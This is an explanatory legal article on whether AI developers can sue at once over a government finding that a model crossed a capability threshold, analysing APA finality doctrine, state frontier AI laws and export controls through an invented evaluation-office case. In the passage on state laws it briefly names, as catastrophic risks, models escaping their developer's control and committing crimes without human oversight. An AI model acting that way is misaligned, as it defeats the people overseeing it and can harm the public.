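# Whether an AI developer can challenge an official capability threshold finding in court at once

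## What a capability threshold finding is and what the finality rule decides

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or government has decided in advance to treat an AI model as needing extra precautions. A capability threshold finding is a government body's official statement that a particular model has reached such a level. The finding may come well before any fine or ban, and the developer may disagree with it. In the United States, whether the developer can immediately challenge the finding in federal court depends mainly on the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the federal statute that lets people sue over agency action. The APA generally allows challenges only to final agency action, which means action that completes the agency's decision-making and has legal consequences. A developer that sues over a finding before being penalised is seeking pre-enforcement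 review, and the government can argue that the suit is too early.

### Thresholds and who applies them

Such findings are easy to dispute, as the example of automating AI research shows. A company whose model could do its researchers' work might build the next model much faster, with fewer people in a position to notice a problem. A legislature worried about this might set the threshold at the point where a model can, without help, choose an experiment, write and run the code for it and draw usable conclusions from the results. Someone then has to decide whether a given model can do that. Two competent teams could reach different answers, because the result depends heavily on which tasks the testers pick, how many attempts they allow, what software they put around the model and how good a researcher they compare it with.

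Lawmakers have often preferred thresholds based on computing power. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from shortly after California's governor vetoed an earlier AI safety bill, SB 1047, explains that these are attractive because anyone can measure the computing power used in training, and a developer can estimate it before training starts. The drawback is that computing power is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and more efficient methods may produce very capable models below the threshold. A capability threshold avoids relying on computing power as a proxy but is less certain. Its drafters can name specific tests, or describe the ability in general words and leave a later official to apply them. The May 2024 version of SB 1047 also covered models that one could reasonably expect to perform as well as a 2024 model above the computing threshold.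 The final version dropped that test and added a minimum training cost of $100 million.

The more general a threshold's wording, the more a finding depends on the judgement of whoever applies it, so it matters who that is. A developer's own assessment and an official finding may use the same tests and reach the same result. But the developer can revise its own assessment at any time, and that assessment is not a government act that a court could set aside. The developer cannot withdraw a finding made by an agency. The EU's AI Act already provides for official findings of roughly this kind. According to the same paper, the European Commission can decide, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, that a general-purpose model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the models that the Act classes as carrying systemic risk.

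### Why the state laws usually leave nothing to challenge

California, New York and Illinois, the first three American states with comprehensive frontier AI laws, instead leave threshold findings to the developer. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires each "large frontier developer" to publish a safety framework and comply with it (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The term covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The framework must describe how the company goes about "defining and assessing thresholds" for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The company therefore chooses the threshold, runs the tests and announces the result.

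The bill amending New York's RAISE Act, which the New York State Senate (2026) printed in January, contains almost the same clause. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, says the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly), also contains the clause, and its duty to have a framework starts in 2028.

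None of the three statutes lists research automation among the dangers it covers. Each defines catastrophic risk by its outcome and by a short list of causes. The outcome is more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The causes are expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. The statutes let a company decide whether to include research automation in its framework, and it might well do so because such automation bears on loss of control.

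Enforcement does not produce an official finding either, at least not in advance. A Californian developer that breaks its own framework, or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's Attorney General can recover, by suing. If the Attorney General believed that a company had wrongly placed its model below its own threshold, the Attorney General would allege this in a lawsuit. The company could contest the allegation there from the first day, without bringing a separate suit. New York's Attorney General can likewise sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's guide to the Illinois act, gives the same figures for that state.

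State agencies in New York and Illinois can impose penalties themselves for paperwork violations, after notice and a hearing. Large developers must file a statement of their business names, addresses, owners and contact persons and pay a share of the agency's costs. The agency can fine them $1,000 a day for failing to file or for leaving false information uncorrected. An order imposing such a fine is an official decision that a company might have grounds to challenge, but it doesn't concern a model's capabilities. Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit from 2028, in which a private firm hired by the developer reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's framework and transparency rules.

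State reports could be a minor exception. From 2028 New York's new AI office must publish an annual report, including any information it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, and a similar Illinois provision applies from 2029. An official could conceivably use such a report to declare that a named model had reached some level of ability. But neither provision attaches a duty to such a statement, and the APA would not govern a challenge to it. The Act covers authorities of the United States government, as the Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2025) explains, and a state office is not one.

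A finding that a developer could challenge under the APA is more likely to come from the federal government. The June 2026 executive order on frontier models set up a voluntary framework under which some developers share models with the government for assessment before release, and officials who assess a model may well write down a conclusion about it. *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), a comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, covers one of the drafts in Congress, a bipartisan discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Like the states, it would rely on company frameworks, but it would add licensed outside verifiers to judge whether a developer's precautions against catastrophic risk were adequate. It would also let the head of a federal AI centre order extra audits.

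### Section 704 and the meaning of "final"

Section 704 of the APA, the U.S. Code's *Actions reviewable* (2020), allows courts to review agency action that another statute makes reviewable, and "final agency action for which there is no other adequate remedy in a court". Congress could therefore write a capability statute that makes the finding itself reviewable. If it has not, a developer suing under the APA has to show that the finding is final.

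The next sentence covers preliminary, procedural and intermediate steps. If a step is not directly reviewable, a court can still review it together with the final action it led to. A developer that has to wait therefore keeps its objections to the finding and can raise them against a later order that rests on it, but the wait may take up most of a model's commercial life. Under the last sentence, action that is otherwise final stays final even if nobody has asked the agency to reconsider, unless an agency rule requires an appeal to a higher official and suspends the action in the meantime.

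Section 706 of the APA requires courts to set aside unlawful "agency action, findings, and conclusions", but the word "findings" does not by itself make a capability threshold finding reviewable. Section 706 governs what a court does with a case that is properly before it, and a developer relying on the APA must first satisfy section 704.

Under the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), agency action is final if it meets two conditions. It must complete the agency's decision-making, rather than being tentative or intermediate, and it must determine rights or obligations or have legal consequences. The administrative law scholar Hickman (2023) observes that the Court presented this test as a synthesis of existing doctrine, and that the test is now the framework for deciding finality. *Bennett* arose from a dispute over irrigation water and endangered fish, and the Court's later decisions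 in *Sackett v. EPA* and *United States Army Corps of Engineers v. Hawkes Co.* (2016) arose under the Clean Water Act. Applying these decisions to the abilities of an AI model requires analogy. The 2026 litigation over the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic is a closer analogy, although the Pentagon designated a company and did not measure a model against a threshold.

Lawyers often raise finality alongside three related doctrines that are easily confused with it. Finality depends on whether the agency has finished deciding and whether its action has legal consequences. Standing requires the plaintiff to have suffered, or be about to suffer, a concrete injury that is traceable to the agency and that a court could probably remedy. Ripeness requires that the dispute be developed enough to decide and that delay would cause real hardship. The Congressional Research Service notes that new restrictions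 backed by serious penalties can be enough to make a challenge to a regulation ripe. Exhaustion sometimes requires the plaintiff to use the agency's own appeal procedures before suing. In an APA case, a court can require this only if a statute or an agency rule does.

A developer can pass one of these tests and fail another. If customers cancel contracts after reading an official finding, the developer's lost money is the kind of injury that standing requires. But the finding may not have changed the developer's legal rights or duties, and commercial harm, however large, cannot replace the legal consequences that *Bennett* requires. An agency may also have reached a final conclusion while a judge still thinks the dispute would be easier to decide once the agency has applied that conclusion in a specific case.

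### An invented example

In this fictional case, a federal Model Evaluation Office has published a research-automation threshold and tests new models against it. On 1 March its director signs a letter telling a developer that its latest model has crossed the threshold. The developer disagrees because it believes the testers gave the model worked solutions to problems very like those in the test. When its own staff ran the same tasks without those solutions, the model did not reach the threshold. The case has three versions, which differ only in the law surrounding the letter.

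Suppose the letter is a report-only finding. The office posts it on its website, and no statute attaches any duty to it. On 2 March the developer may train, sell and use the model just as it did in February, but its customers, investors and insurers can read the finding.

Now suppose it is a duty-triggering finding. Under the governing statute, a developer whose model has crossed the threshold must immediately tighten security around the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and report to the office whenever it uses the model in its own AI research. The penalty is up to $1 million for each day of non-compliance, so a developer that trusted its own tests and changed nothing would face up to $30 million after thirty days. A real proposal contains a similar daily penalty. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that the Great American AI Act draft would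 allow fines of up to $1 million per violation and count each day as a separate violation, though the fines would apply to breaches of a developer's general duties.

In the remaining version, the letter is a finding that permits a later order. The developer has no new duty on 1 March, but the Secretary of Commerce gains the power to restrict the release or use of this model. The statute does not require the Secretary to use that power and sets no deadline, so an order might come in April, the following year, or never.

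## Whether the Administrative Procedure Act applies to the finding

In the invented example, a federal office signed the letter under an ordinary statute, so the developer could at least argue that the finding was final under the APA. It might have no APA claim if someone else had made the finding, or if the office had used certain national security powers. A lawyer would check who made the finding, and under what power, before turning to *Bennett*.

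### Federal agencies, private evaluators and state offices

The APA covers federal authorities, including an office within another agency. According to the Congressional Research Service, it generally covers the whole executive branch, including independent regulators, but not courts-martial, military commissions or military authorities in the field in wartime. A testing office inside the Commerce Department would easily be covered.

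The Administrative Procedure Act probably also covers the National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's signals intelligence agency. This matters because the White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, calls for a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and leaves it to the NSA Director to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model", according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). That decision would be close to a capability threshold finding, although it concerns hacking and not the automation of research. The government could argue that the Act does not apply because the Director is using power delegated by the President. District courts have disagreed about whether to treat such decisions as the President's own.

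A private evaluator is not normally an authority of the United States, even if it needs a federal licence. A developer that disputes a private evaluator's conclusion would have to rely on its contract with the evaluator or on an ordinary civil claim such as negligence. The developer can sue under the APA only if an agency adopts the conclusion or acts on it, for instance after the evaluator refers a danger to the Secretary of Commerce. If Congress made a private firm's finding binding without agency oversight, the developer could also argue that Congress had unconstitutionally given government power to a private body. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a telephone subsidy programme that a private company helps to run, but the company's role was advisory and the federal regulator kept the power to decide.

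A developer must challenge a state office's finding in state court, under that state's procedure. In New York this is usually Article 78 of the Civil Practice Law and Rules, which lets a person ask a judge to annul a state body's decision because it was arbitrary or legally mistaken. The usual deadline is four months from when the decision becomes final and binding, so a developer that waits for a penalty may lose its chance to contest the finding this way. New York's highest court treats a decision as final if the agency has reached a definitive position that causes actual, concrete injury, and further administrative steps could not prevent or greatly reduce that injury. A developer that had lost contracts might find this test easier to meet than *Bennett*'s requirement of legal consequences.

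### When an expert body reports and the President decides

Congress could have an expert office test models and report to the President, who would decide what to do. Two Supreme Court decisions suggest that a developer would then struggle to get a court to review the tests at any stage.

The Supreme Court decided the earlier case, *Franklin v. Massachusetts*, in 1992. For the 1990 census, the Census Bureau assigned 922,819 military personnel serving overseas to states using the "home of record" in their personnel files, which is the state a person declares on entering the military. That choice moved a seat in the House of Representatives from Massachusetts to Washington State. It was open to dispute because the Bureau had used the same records in 1970 but left overseas personnel out of the state counts in 1980, after finding that they tended to declare states with low or no income tax. A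 three-judge district court held the allocation arbitrary and ordered a recalculation.

The Supreme Court reversed without deciding whether the method was reasonable under the APA. By statute, the Secretary of Commerce reports the census totals to the President, who calculates how many seats each state gets and sends the result to Congress. States are not entitled to a particular number of seats until the President sends that result, and the figures can change before then. No statute required the President to use the Secretary's figures or prevented him from having the Secretary revise the census, and the department's press release warned that it might still correct the count. The Court concluded that the report was "more like a tentative recommendation than a final and binding determination".

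Massachusetts had argued that the President's part was pure arithmetic. The Court replied that the President could still direct the policy judgements behind the numbers, even if the calculation itself was mechanical. It also held that the President is not an agency under the APA, because Congress would have to expressly allow courts to review how a President performs statutory duties for abuse of discretion. Courts could still hear constitutional claims, and the Court considered and rejected one.

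The President had less freedom in *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), a Supreme Court case about military base closures. Under a 1990 statute, the Secretary of Defense proposed closures to an independent commission, which held public hearings and sent its own list to the President. The President had to accept or reject the whole list. If he rejected it, the commission could send a revised list, and if he rejected that too, no bases would close under the statute that year. Congress could block an approved list within 45 days.

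In 1991 the commission recommended closing or realigning 82 bases, including the Philadelphia Naval Shipyard. President George H. W. Bush approved the list, and the House voted 364 to 60 against blocking it. Opponents of the shipyard's closure sued, alleging that the commission had used improper criteria, met the Navy in private and left information out of the record until after the public hearings. A developer might similarly complain that an evaluation office had departed from its published test procedure.

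The Court held that the commission's report was not final because no base would close without the President's approval, even though he could not remove individual bases from the list. The plaintiffs had no APA claim against the President's decision either, since he is not an agency. The court of appeals had reasoned that a President who exceeds a statute also violates the constitutional separation of powers. All nine justices rejected that argument. They held that even if courts can sometimes review a claim that a President has violated a statute, a court cannot do so where the statute leaves the decision to the President's discretion. Nothing in the 1990 statute stopped the President from approving a list that the commission had drawn up improperly. Only five justices joined the part of the opinion on finality. The other four would have held that the base-closure statute itself ruled out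 review.

A capability statute on this model could leave a developer unable to contest the testing under the APA at any stage, because the office's report would come too early for review and the President's order would not be agency action. The developer might still be able to sue the officials who carry out the order. In *Marland v. Trump* (2020), a federal judge in Pennsylvania accepted that President Trump's executive order on TikTok was outside the APA, but blocked the Commerce Department's restrictions implementing it.

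### When the report goes to a cabinet secretary

In one version of the invented example, the Secretary of Commerce decides whether to restrict the model. Part of *Franklin* still applies there. The Court compared the census report to "the ruling of a subordinate official", a phrase from an earlier case about an ordinary agency, so the point does not depend on the President's special position. Lower courts have applied the Supreme Court's reasoning to dealings between agencies. In *Jacobus v. Huerta* (2013), a federal court in West Virginia held that the Federal Aviation Administration's nomination of someone for the terrorist watchlist was not final, because other agencies had to vet the nomination before it reached the body that keeps the list.

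The President's exemption from the APA does not extend to the Secretary, who heads an agency. A court can therefore review the Secretary's order and, under section 704, the finding behind it. The developer would have to wait for the order, but it would not lose APA review altogether.

*Dalton* still helps the government oppose an early suit. The Court held that the base-closure commission's list was not final, even though the 1990 statute required the list before bases could be closed under it. It therefore isn't enough for a developer to show that the finding gave the Secretary power to act. In *Bennett* the Court distinguished *Franklin* and *Dalton* because the reports in those cases were purely advisory, while the wildlife agency's opinion changed the legal position of the agency that received it.

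Much would depend on how Congress wrote the statute. If the Secretary may reject the finding or order new tests, the arrangement resembles the one in *Franklin*. The developer has a better argument if the finding is conclusive and the Secretary chooses only the restriction, but *Dalton* shows that a report is not final merely because the decision-maker cannot edit it. If the developer's duties begin as soon as the office signs the letter, neither case helps the government much, because those duties do not depend on anyone else's decision.

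### Whether a bare finding is "agency action"

Even a federal agency's finding is reviewable under the APA only if it is "agency action". Section 551(13) defines this as all or part of a rule, order, licence, sanction or grant of relief, the equivalent or denial of one of these, or a failure to act. The definition does not mention findings. The Congressional Research Service reports that some courts have refused to review agencies' publications, press releases and negotiating positions because they did not fit the definition.

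The threshold would probably be a rule if the agency adopted it as a binding standard for future cases. A finding about one existing model is closer to an order, which the APA defines as an agency's final disposition of a matter other than rulemaking. An order can be declaratory, stating a legal position without commanding anyone to act. If a statute sets up a proceeding to decide whether a model is covered, the decision that ends the proceeding fits the definition of an order well. A test result that an official includes in a public report fits less clearly, because it is hard to identify a matter that the official has disposed of.

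A duty-triggering finding should therefore qualify as an order. The developer could also call it a sanction, since the APA defines "sanction" to include requirements and restrictions. A report-only finding is much harder to fit into the list. If a finding permits a later order, the government could describe the finding as one part of an order that nobody has yet issued.

The developer might instead ask the office to withdraw the finding, then challenge a refusal as a denial of relief. This is more likely to work if a statute or rule gives the developer a right to apply for withdrawal. If every refusal counted as a denial of relief, a company could turn a press release into agency action by asking the agency to withdraw it.

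A court would probably hesitate to let secrecy alone defeat review of a classified NSA determination that had legal effects. The government could argue otherwise from *Franklin*, where the Supreme Court called the census report an "unusual candidate" for agency action, partly because the Secretary did not publish it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and compiled no official record. A classified determination might share both features, but the decision in *Franklin* depended on the President's later role.

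### Findings made as export control decisions

Congress has exempted some regimes from APA review, and export control is the most important for AI developers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows the Commerce Department to require licences for exports of sensitive goods and technology. Section 4821 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts functions exercised under that statute from the APA's sections on judicial review and most of its procedural rules, with two narrow exceptions. If the department makes a capability finding as part of an export control decision, the developer can't challenge the finding under the APA, even when the decision is plainly final.

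The government has already restricted AI models through what appears to be this power. In June 2026, shortly after Anthropic released its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company by letter that it would need a licence to give any foreign person access to them. According to an essay in the Harvard Law Review, the letter imposed the requirement on the models themselves and did not mention particular outputs. Working from press reports, the legal site Just Security judged that the 2018 statute was the most likely basis, and noted that the department regularly uses private letters to impose licence requirements on particular exporters. The head of the department's export control bureau later told Congress that there had been no interagency review and that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026). The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June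 (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

A developer in that position can still bring constitutional claims. It can also claim that the agency acted *ultra vires*, or beyond its legal powers, but the courts have made this claim very difficult to win. In the D.C. Circuit's *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce* (2022), the delivery company challenged a rule that made it liable for helping to deliver unlawful exports even if it did not know that they were unlawful. The court set three conditions for an *ultra vires* claim:

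- Congress has not expressly ruled out all judicial review.
- The plaintiff has no other procedure for getting the claim reviewed.
- The agency has plainly exceeded its powers and violated a specific, clear and mandatory prohibition in the statute.

FedEx argued for a less demanding test because Congress had removed only APA review. The court disagreed and ruled against FedEx, holding that ordinary errors of law or fact are not enough to win. FedEx did not appeal the district court's dismissal of its constitutional claim.

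In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022), the D.C. Circuit considered a challenge to a disputed factual finding. The Commerce Department had concluded that a spinning mill in Xinjiang used forced labour and put it on the Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign parties. The company denied this and argued that the department had not given the "specific and articulable facts" that its own regulation required. The court doubted that violating a regulation, rather than a statute, could ever support an *ultra vires* claim, and held that this claim would fail even if it could. It added that courts owe the executive extra deference on national security. A developer complaining that the testers had given its model worked solutions would face the same difficulty, because that is also a dispute about evidence. The developer would have a stronger claim if the statute expressly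 prohibited findings about models below a certain size and the department had made one anyway.

Both decisions came before *Loper Bright* (2024), in which the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. *BIS Meets Loper Bright* (Moloney, 2025) argues that this exposes the department's broad use of "national security" to more litigation. The ruling may help exporters less than the paper suggests, because it interpreted the APA's review provisions, from which Congress exempted export controls.

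The Supreme Court's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025) has since confirmed how narrow *ultra vires* claims are. Texas and a local landowner challenged a licence to store spent nuclear fuel, but neither had become a party to the licensing proceeding, as the review statute required. The Court held, by six votes to three, that they could not sue. It said their *ultra vires* claim was really an ordinary argument about statutory authority, and was unavailable anyway because the intervention process gave them another route to court. The second reason also matters outside export control. If a capability statute gives the developer an adequate appeal against the eventual order, the developer probably can't use an *ultra vires* claim to challenge the finding sooner.

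The Defense Production Act, which President Biden used in 2023 to require reports from AI developers, has a narrower exemption than the export control law. It exempts its regulations from sections 551 to 559 of the APA, but the exemption in the U.S. Code does not list the judicial review sections, 701 to 706. A developer could argue that Congress meant to leave review in place.

The government might also split a decision between two agencies. Suppose the NSA Director finds that a model has crossed a threshold, and the Commerce Department relies on that finding to require an export licence. The licence requirement would be final but exempt from the Act. The exemption should not cover the finding, which would not be an export control function, but a court might hold that the finding was only a preliminary step. A developer that sues early is usually told to raise its objections when the final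 order arrives, but here it could not do so under the Act because that order would be exempt. The developer would therefore have a strong argument for reviewing the finding at once, though it would still have to show that the finding was final.

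## Whether the agency has finished deciding

*Bennett*'s first condition is that the agency has finished deciding. The action must mark the "consummation" of the agency's decision-making process and must not be "merely tentative or interlocutory". An interlocutory ruling is one made partway through a proceeding. Funk's *Make My Day! Dirty Harry and Final Agency Action* (2016) traces the quoted wording in part to a 1948 airline case. For a capability threshold finding, a court would ask whether anyone in the government still has to decide if the model crossed the threshold.

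### A finding that only opens a proceeding

The leading case concerns a hurried finding by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). In May 1973, during a gasoline shortage, Senator Henry Jackson asked the FTC to report on the oil industry within thirty days. The FTC questioned three officers of Standard Oil of California and subpoenaed some of the company's records. On 18 July, before receiving the records, it issued a complaint against eight oil companies, stating that it had "reason to believe" they were competing unfairly. The statute required the FTC to hold that belief before it could start a case. Standard Oil asked the FTC to withdraw the complaint, and the FTC refused. The company then sued, alleging that the FTC had given in to political pressure and had too little evidence to support its stated belief.

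In *Federal Trade Commission v. Standard Oil Company of California* (1980), the Supreme Court held that the FTC's complaint against the company was not final. The Court accepted that the FTC had decided it had reason to believe the law was being broken. But this was only a "threshold determination that further inquiry is warranted", where "threshold" means a first step. The company could still dispute the charges before an administrative law judge and appeal to the full Commission. Even if it lost there, no order would bind it until the courts had finished reviewing the case or the time for seeking review had passed.

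Standard Oil argued that it had done all it could by asking the FTC to withdraw the complaint. The Court replied that the company had confused exhaustion with finality. The request might have exhausted the company's remedies inside the agency, but the FTC's refusal did not make the complaint any more definitive. The same would apply if an evaluation office refused a developer's request to withdraw a preliminary finding.

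Justice Stevens agreed with the result but pointed out that the company would probably never get meaningful review of its complaint. If the FTC eventually proved its case, no court would excuse the company just because the evidence had turned up late, and if the company won, it would have nothing left to challenge. The majority answered that avoiding unnecessary court cases is one of the main reasons for making companies wait.

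A developer could still cite the decision if the government argued that a capability finding was not "agency action" at all. The Court held that the complaint was agency action because it was part of a final disposition, and it quoted legislative history that counted supporting findings as agency action. Justice Stevens thought the majority had misread the definition.

*Standard Oil* would fit a statute under which an office first finds reason to suspect that a model has crossed a threshold and then runs a full evaluation. It fits less well if the office has already run the full evaluation and is announcing the result in its letter.

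### Who has the power to decide

Courts look at the substance of an action, not just its label, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defining Final Agency Action for APA and CRA Review* (2026). One sign that an agency has not finished deciding is that a subordinate official issued the statement and someone more senior could still review it.

The D.C. Circuit relied on that sign in Judge Wilkins's opinion in *Soundboard Association v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018). Soundboard software lets telemarketers play recorded clips to the people they call. In 2009 an FTC official advised one company that the agency's robocall rules did not cover the software. In November 2016, after consumer complaints, the same official withdrew that advice in a letter. She wrote that soundboard calls would be lawful only if they met the robocall rules, and gave the industry six months to adjust.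 A trade association sued, and the D.C. Circuit held 2–1 that the letter was not final.

The official had written that these were the staff's views and did not bind the Commission, which was consistent with the FTC's regulations. If the Commission itself gives advice, it must notify the company before withdrawing it, and it will not bring a case over actions the company took in good-faith reliance on it. Staff advice has neither protection. The association could still ask the Commission for its own opinion, and the Commission would have to vote before bringing a case against anyone.

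The association said the letter would force companies to close. The majority answered that harm to an industry does not affect whether an agency has finished deciding. Otherwise, it reasoned, a company might be able to sue over a letter that a paralegal wrote without authority.

Judge Millett's dissent would help a developer more. Staff had written 57 of the 59 advisory opinions on the FTC's website, and she found no sign that the Commission had ever reviewed one of them. The regulations gave the association no right of appeal, and the official had called the rule's meaning plain. Millett concluded that the staff letter was, in practice, the agency's final decision. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2019 (Mauro and Coyle, 2019, *Justices Won't Be Sounding Board on 'Final Agency Action'*).

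The closest case to a capability evaluation is *Jake's Fireworks Inc. v. United States Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2024, opinion by Judge Motz), because it also began with government tests of a product. Between 2014 and 2018, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) sampled fireworks from a large importer. About a third of the samples appeared to contain too much explosive, which would make them banned hazardous substances. The agency's compliance office sent the importer notices that asked it to stop distributing the fireworks and destroy its stock, and warned of civil and criminal penalties for selling banned goods.

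The importer sued in 2019. A district judge dismissed the case, partly because the importer could still ask the compliance office for an informal hearing. The importer then asked for one, but the office refused to hold a hearing or reconsider the results, saying the notices were only an initial determination. When the importer sued again, it said that fear of penalties had kept it from selling fireworks worth more than $2.6 million. The judge dismissed that case too, and the Fourth Circuit unanimously affirmed.

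The appeals court found that, under the statutes and regulations, only the commissioners could determine that a product was banned, authorise an administrative complaint or refer the matter to the Justice Department. They could have delegated their power to decide but had not. The importer pointed out that some notices said the goods "must be destroyed within 90 days". The court read this as applying only if the importer chose to destroy them, and added that the notices would not be final whatever words the staff had used. It also worried that staff would stop giving informal warnings if companies could sue over them.

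The Supreme Court declined to review the decision in May 2025 (Capriel, 2025, *Justices Decline Fireworks Co.'s Challenge To CPSC Notices*). The government's *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition* (Harris, Roth and colleagues, 2025) had described the notices as advice and a request for voluntary action. In its petition, Jake's Fireworks (2024) had argued that agencies could manipulate finality to get "voluntary" compliance without review. The Pacific Legal Foundation, which represented the importer, raises the serious objection that the CPSC has no deadline for making its decision final. The importer had asked for the hearing that the first judge mentioned, and the refusal left it no closer to a decision it could challenge. An AI developer could also be left without a decision to challenge for as long as its model was worth selling.

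In the invented example, the director of the Model Evaluation Office signed the letter. If the statute gives the power to make findings to the office or its director, the signature should not be an obstacle to finality. If it gives that power to a cabinet secretary, the developer would need to show that the secretary had delegated it. Millett cited a 2014 decision in which the Tenth Circuit treated an executive director's decision as final because the agency had delegated the matter to the director. A general description of the director's duties would probably not be enough, since the importer in *Jake's Fireworks* relied on one without success.

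### Steps that the agency still has to take

An official with the power to decide may still have to take another step first. In *Reliable Automatic Sprinkler Co., Inc. v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2003), the agency's staff had investigated sprinkler heads that the company made between 1973 and 1983. The staff wrote that they intended to make a preliminary determination that the sprinklers were a substantial hazard, and asked the company to take voluntary action. The company accepted that the agency had not finally decided whether the sprinklers were dangerous, but sued, arguing that the agency had no power over them because they were not "consumer products".

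The D.C. Circuit held that the company also had to wait to argue in court that the law did not cover its sprinklers. The CPSC could not make a binding determination without a formal hearing, where the company could make the same argument. The court saw no reason to intervene while the company could still change the agency's mind. If an AI statute provides a similar hearing, a developer that denies having a covered model would probably have to go through it before suing.

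The court distinguished *Ciba-Geigy v. EPA* (1986), in which a pesticide maker got early review. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had demanded immediate changes to the product's label, stated its position without qualification and refused to hold a hearing. This helps explain why a refused hearing made the agency's position final in *Ciba-Geigy* but not in *Jake's Fireworks*. A refused hearing helps the developer if the refusal comes from an agency that has stated its definitive position, but not if it comes from staff whose superiors have not yet considered the matter.

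The Fifth Circuit's *Sayegh de Kewayfati v. Bondi*, decided in January 2026, shows how long a court may make someone wait. Two Venezuelans applied for asylum while they held Temporary Protected Status, which lets people stay in the United States for a limited period. The immigration service denied their applications, told them they could not appeal, and said it would not refer their cases to an immigration court while they held that status. They sued because they had no other way to contest the denials at the time.

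The court held that the asylum denials were not final, as Damonta Morgan explains in Notice & Comment's *Sayegh v. Bondi*. It treated asylum as a single process that runs from the immigration service to an immigration judge and then to the Board of Immigration Appeals. The applicants' protected status had only postponed the later stages. A government lawyer could cite this decision to argue that a capability finding is not final even if the next step has no date. The developer could respond that the applicants could still renew their claims before an immigration judge, whereas the AI statute might not assign anyone to reconsider the model's abilities.

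An internal appeal has a different effect. The Army Corps of Engineers decides whether land contains federally regulated wetlands, and landowners have 60 days to appeal a decision within the agency to a review officer who took no part in it. When Funk wrote in 2016, three federal appeals courts had disagreed about whether landowners could sue over these decisions. All three agreed that the Corps had finished deciding, and they disagreed only about the decisions' legal consequences.

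Section 704 usually lets a developer skip such an appeal. But a developer that asks the office to reconsider may have to wait for the answer before suing. In *State of Mississippi v. Department of Energy* (2026), Judge Oldham described a doctrine called incurable prematurity, under which an otherwise final rule is not final for a party whose request for reconsideration is still pending. A later refusal does not make a premature suit valid, so the party has to file again. A developer that wants to sue quickly should therefore be careful about formally requesting reconsideration.

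The choice of court can also matter because the Fourth and Fifth Circuits treat finality as a limit on their jurisdiction, so judges there must check it even if the government does not raise it. The D.C. Circuit treats finality as part of the plaintiff's claim, and the government can concede it. The soundboard association also made a mistake that a developer could avoid. It presented its free-speech objections only as claims under the APA, so they failed with the rest of its case.

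### Testing a model in stages

An evaluation office might run initial tests, send the developer a draft, sign a finding and test the model again after an update. An initial score is not final, because someone with authority still has to decide what it means. Publishing the score would not change that. In the oil dispute, Senator Jackson published the FTC staff's preliminary report even though the Commission had told him it had not evaluated or approved the report.

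A draft is also tentative if the office invites the developer to respond before the director signs. The developer should still raise its objections at that stage. In the invented example, the office might accept the developer's complaint about the worked solutions and rerun the tests. If it does not, the objection will be in the official record, which is normally the only evidence a court considers in a later APA case.

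Once an authorised official signs a finding that needs no further approval, the office has usually finished deciding. The Supreme Court said in both *Sackett* and *Hawkes* that the mere possibility of revision does not stop a definitive decision from being final. Agencies can nearly always reconsider, so a contrary rule would leave courts very little to review. A standard sentence reserving the right to revise the finding should not help the government much. In an earlier case, the D.C. Circuit had dismissed as boilerplate an agency's vague statement that it might issue more guidance. In *Soundboard*, Wilkins contrasted that statement with the staff letter's disclaimer, which reflected specific FTC regulations.

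A planned re-test could affect whether the finding is final if the office must decide the same question again before it can treat the finding as settled. Two kinds of federal rule offer a comparison. An "interim final rule" takes effect while the public comments on it, and courts have held that such a rule can be final even though the agency may amend it. A "direct final rule" also comes out without prior comment, but the agency generally withdraws it if someone objects. The Congressional Research Service reports that one court held such a rule non-final until the comment period ended, because the agency had to withdraw it if it received any adverse comment.

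The *Mississippi* case involved a direct final rule on the energy efficiency of stoves, which the Department of Energy published in February 2024. By statute, the department had to accept comments for at least 110 days and withdraw the rule if an adverse comment might provide a reasonable basis for doing so. Several states objected, and the department rejected their objections on 12 August. The states sued 59 days later. The department argued that they were too late because the 60-day period for suing had started in February.

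The Fifth Circuit disagreed, reasoning that the department had not finished deciding until it rejected the objections. The court was interpreting a filing deadline in an energy statute, and its reasoning let the states' challenge go ahead, while the government would use that reasoning to stop a developer's challenge. Even so, Oldham borrowed *Bennett*'s test, and the logic extends to a finding if the law requires an office to reconsider it.

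Suppose the director's letter of 1 March says the office will repeat the tests on 1 June without the worked solutions and then confirm or withdraw the finding. A court would probably tell the developer to wait until June. The developer would have a stronger case if the finding took full effect in March and the June test was only a chance to reconsider, because the finding would then resemble an interim final rule. If a statute also required the office to withdraw the finding after a lower score, the result would be uncertain. The developer would have immediate duties, but under *Soundboard* the burden of those duties does not show that the agency has finished deciding.

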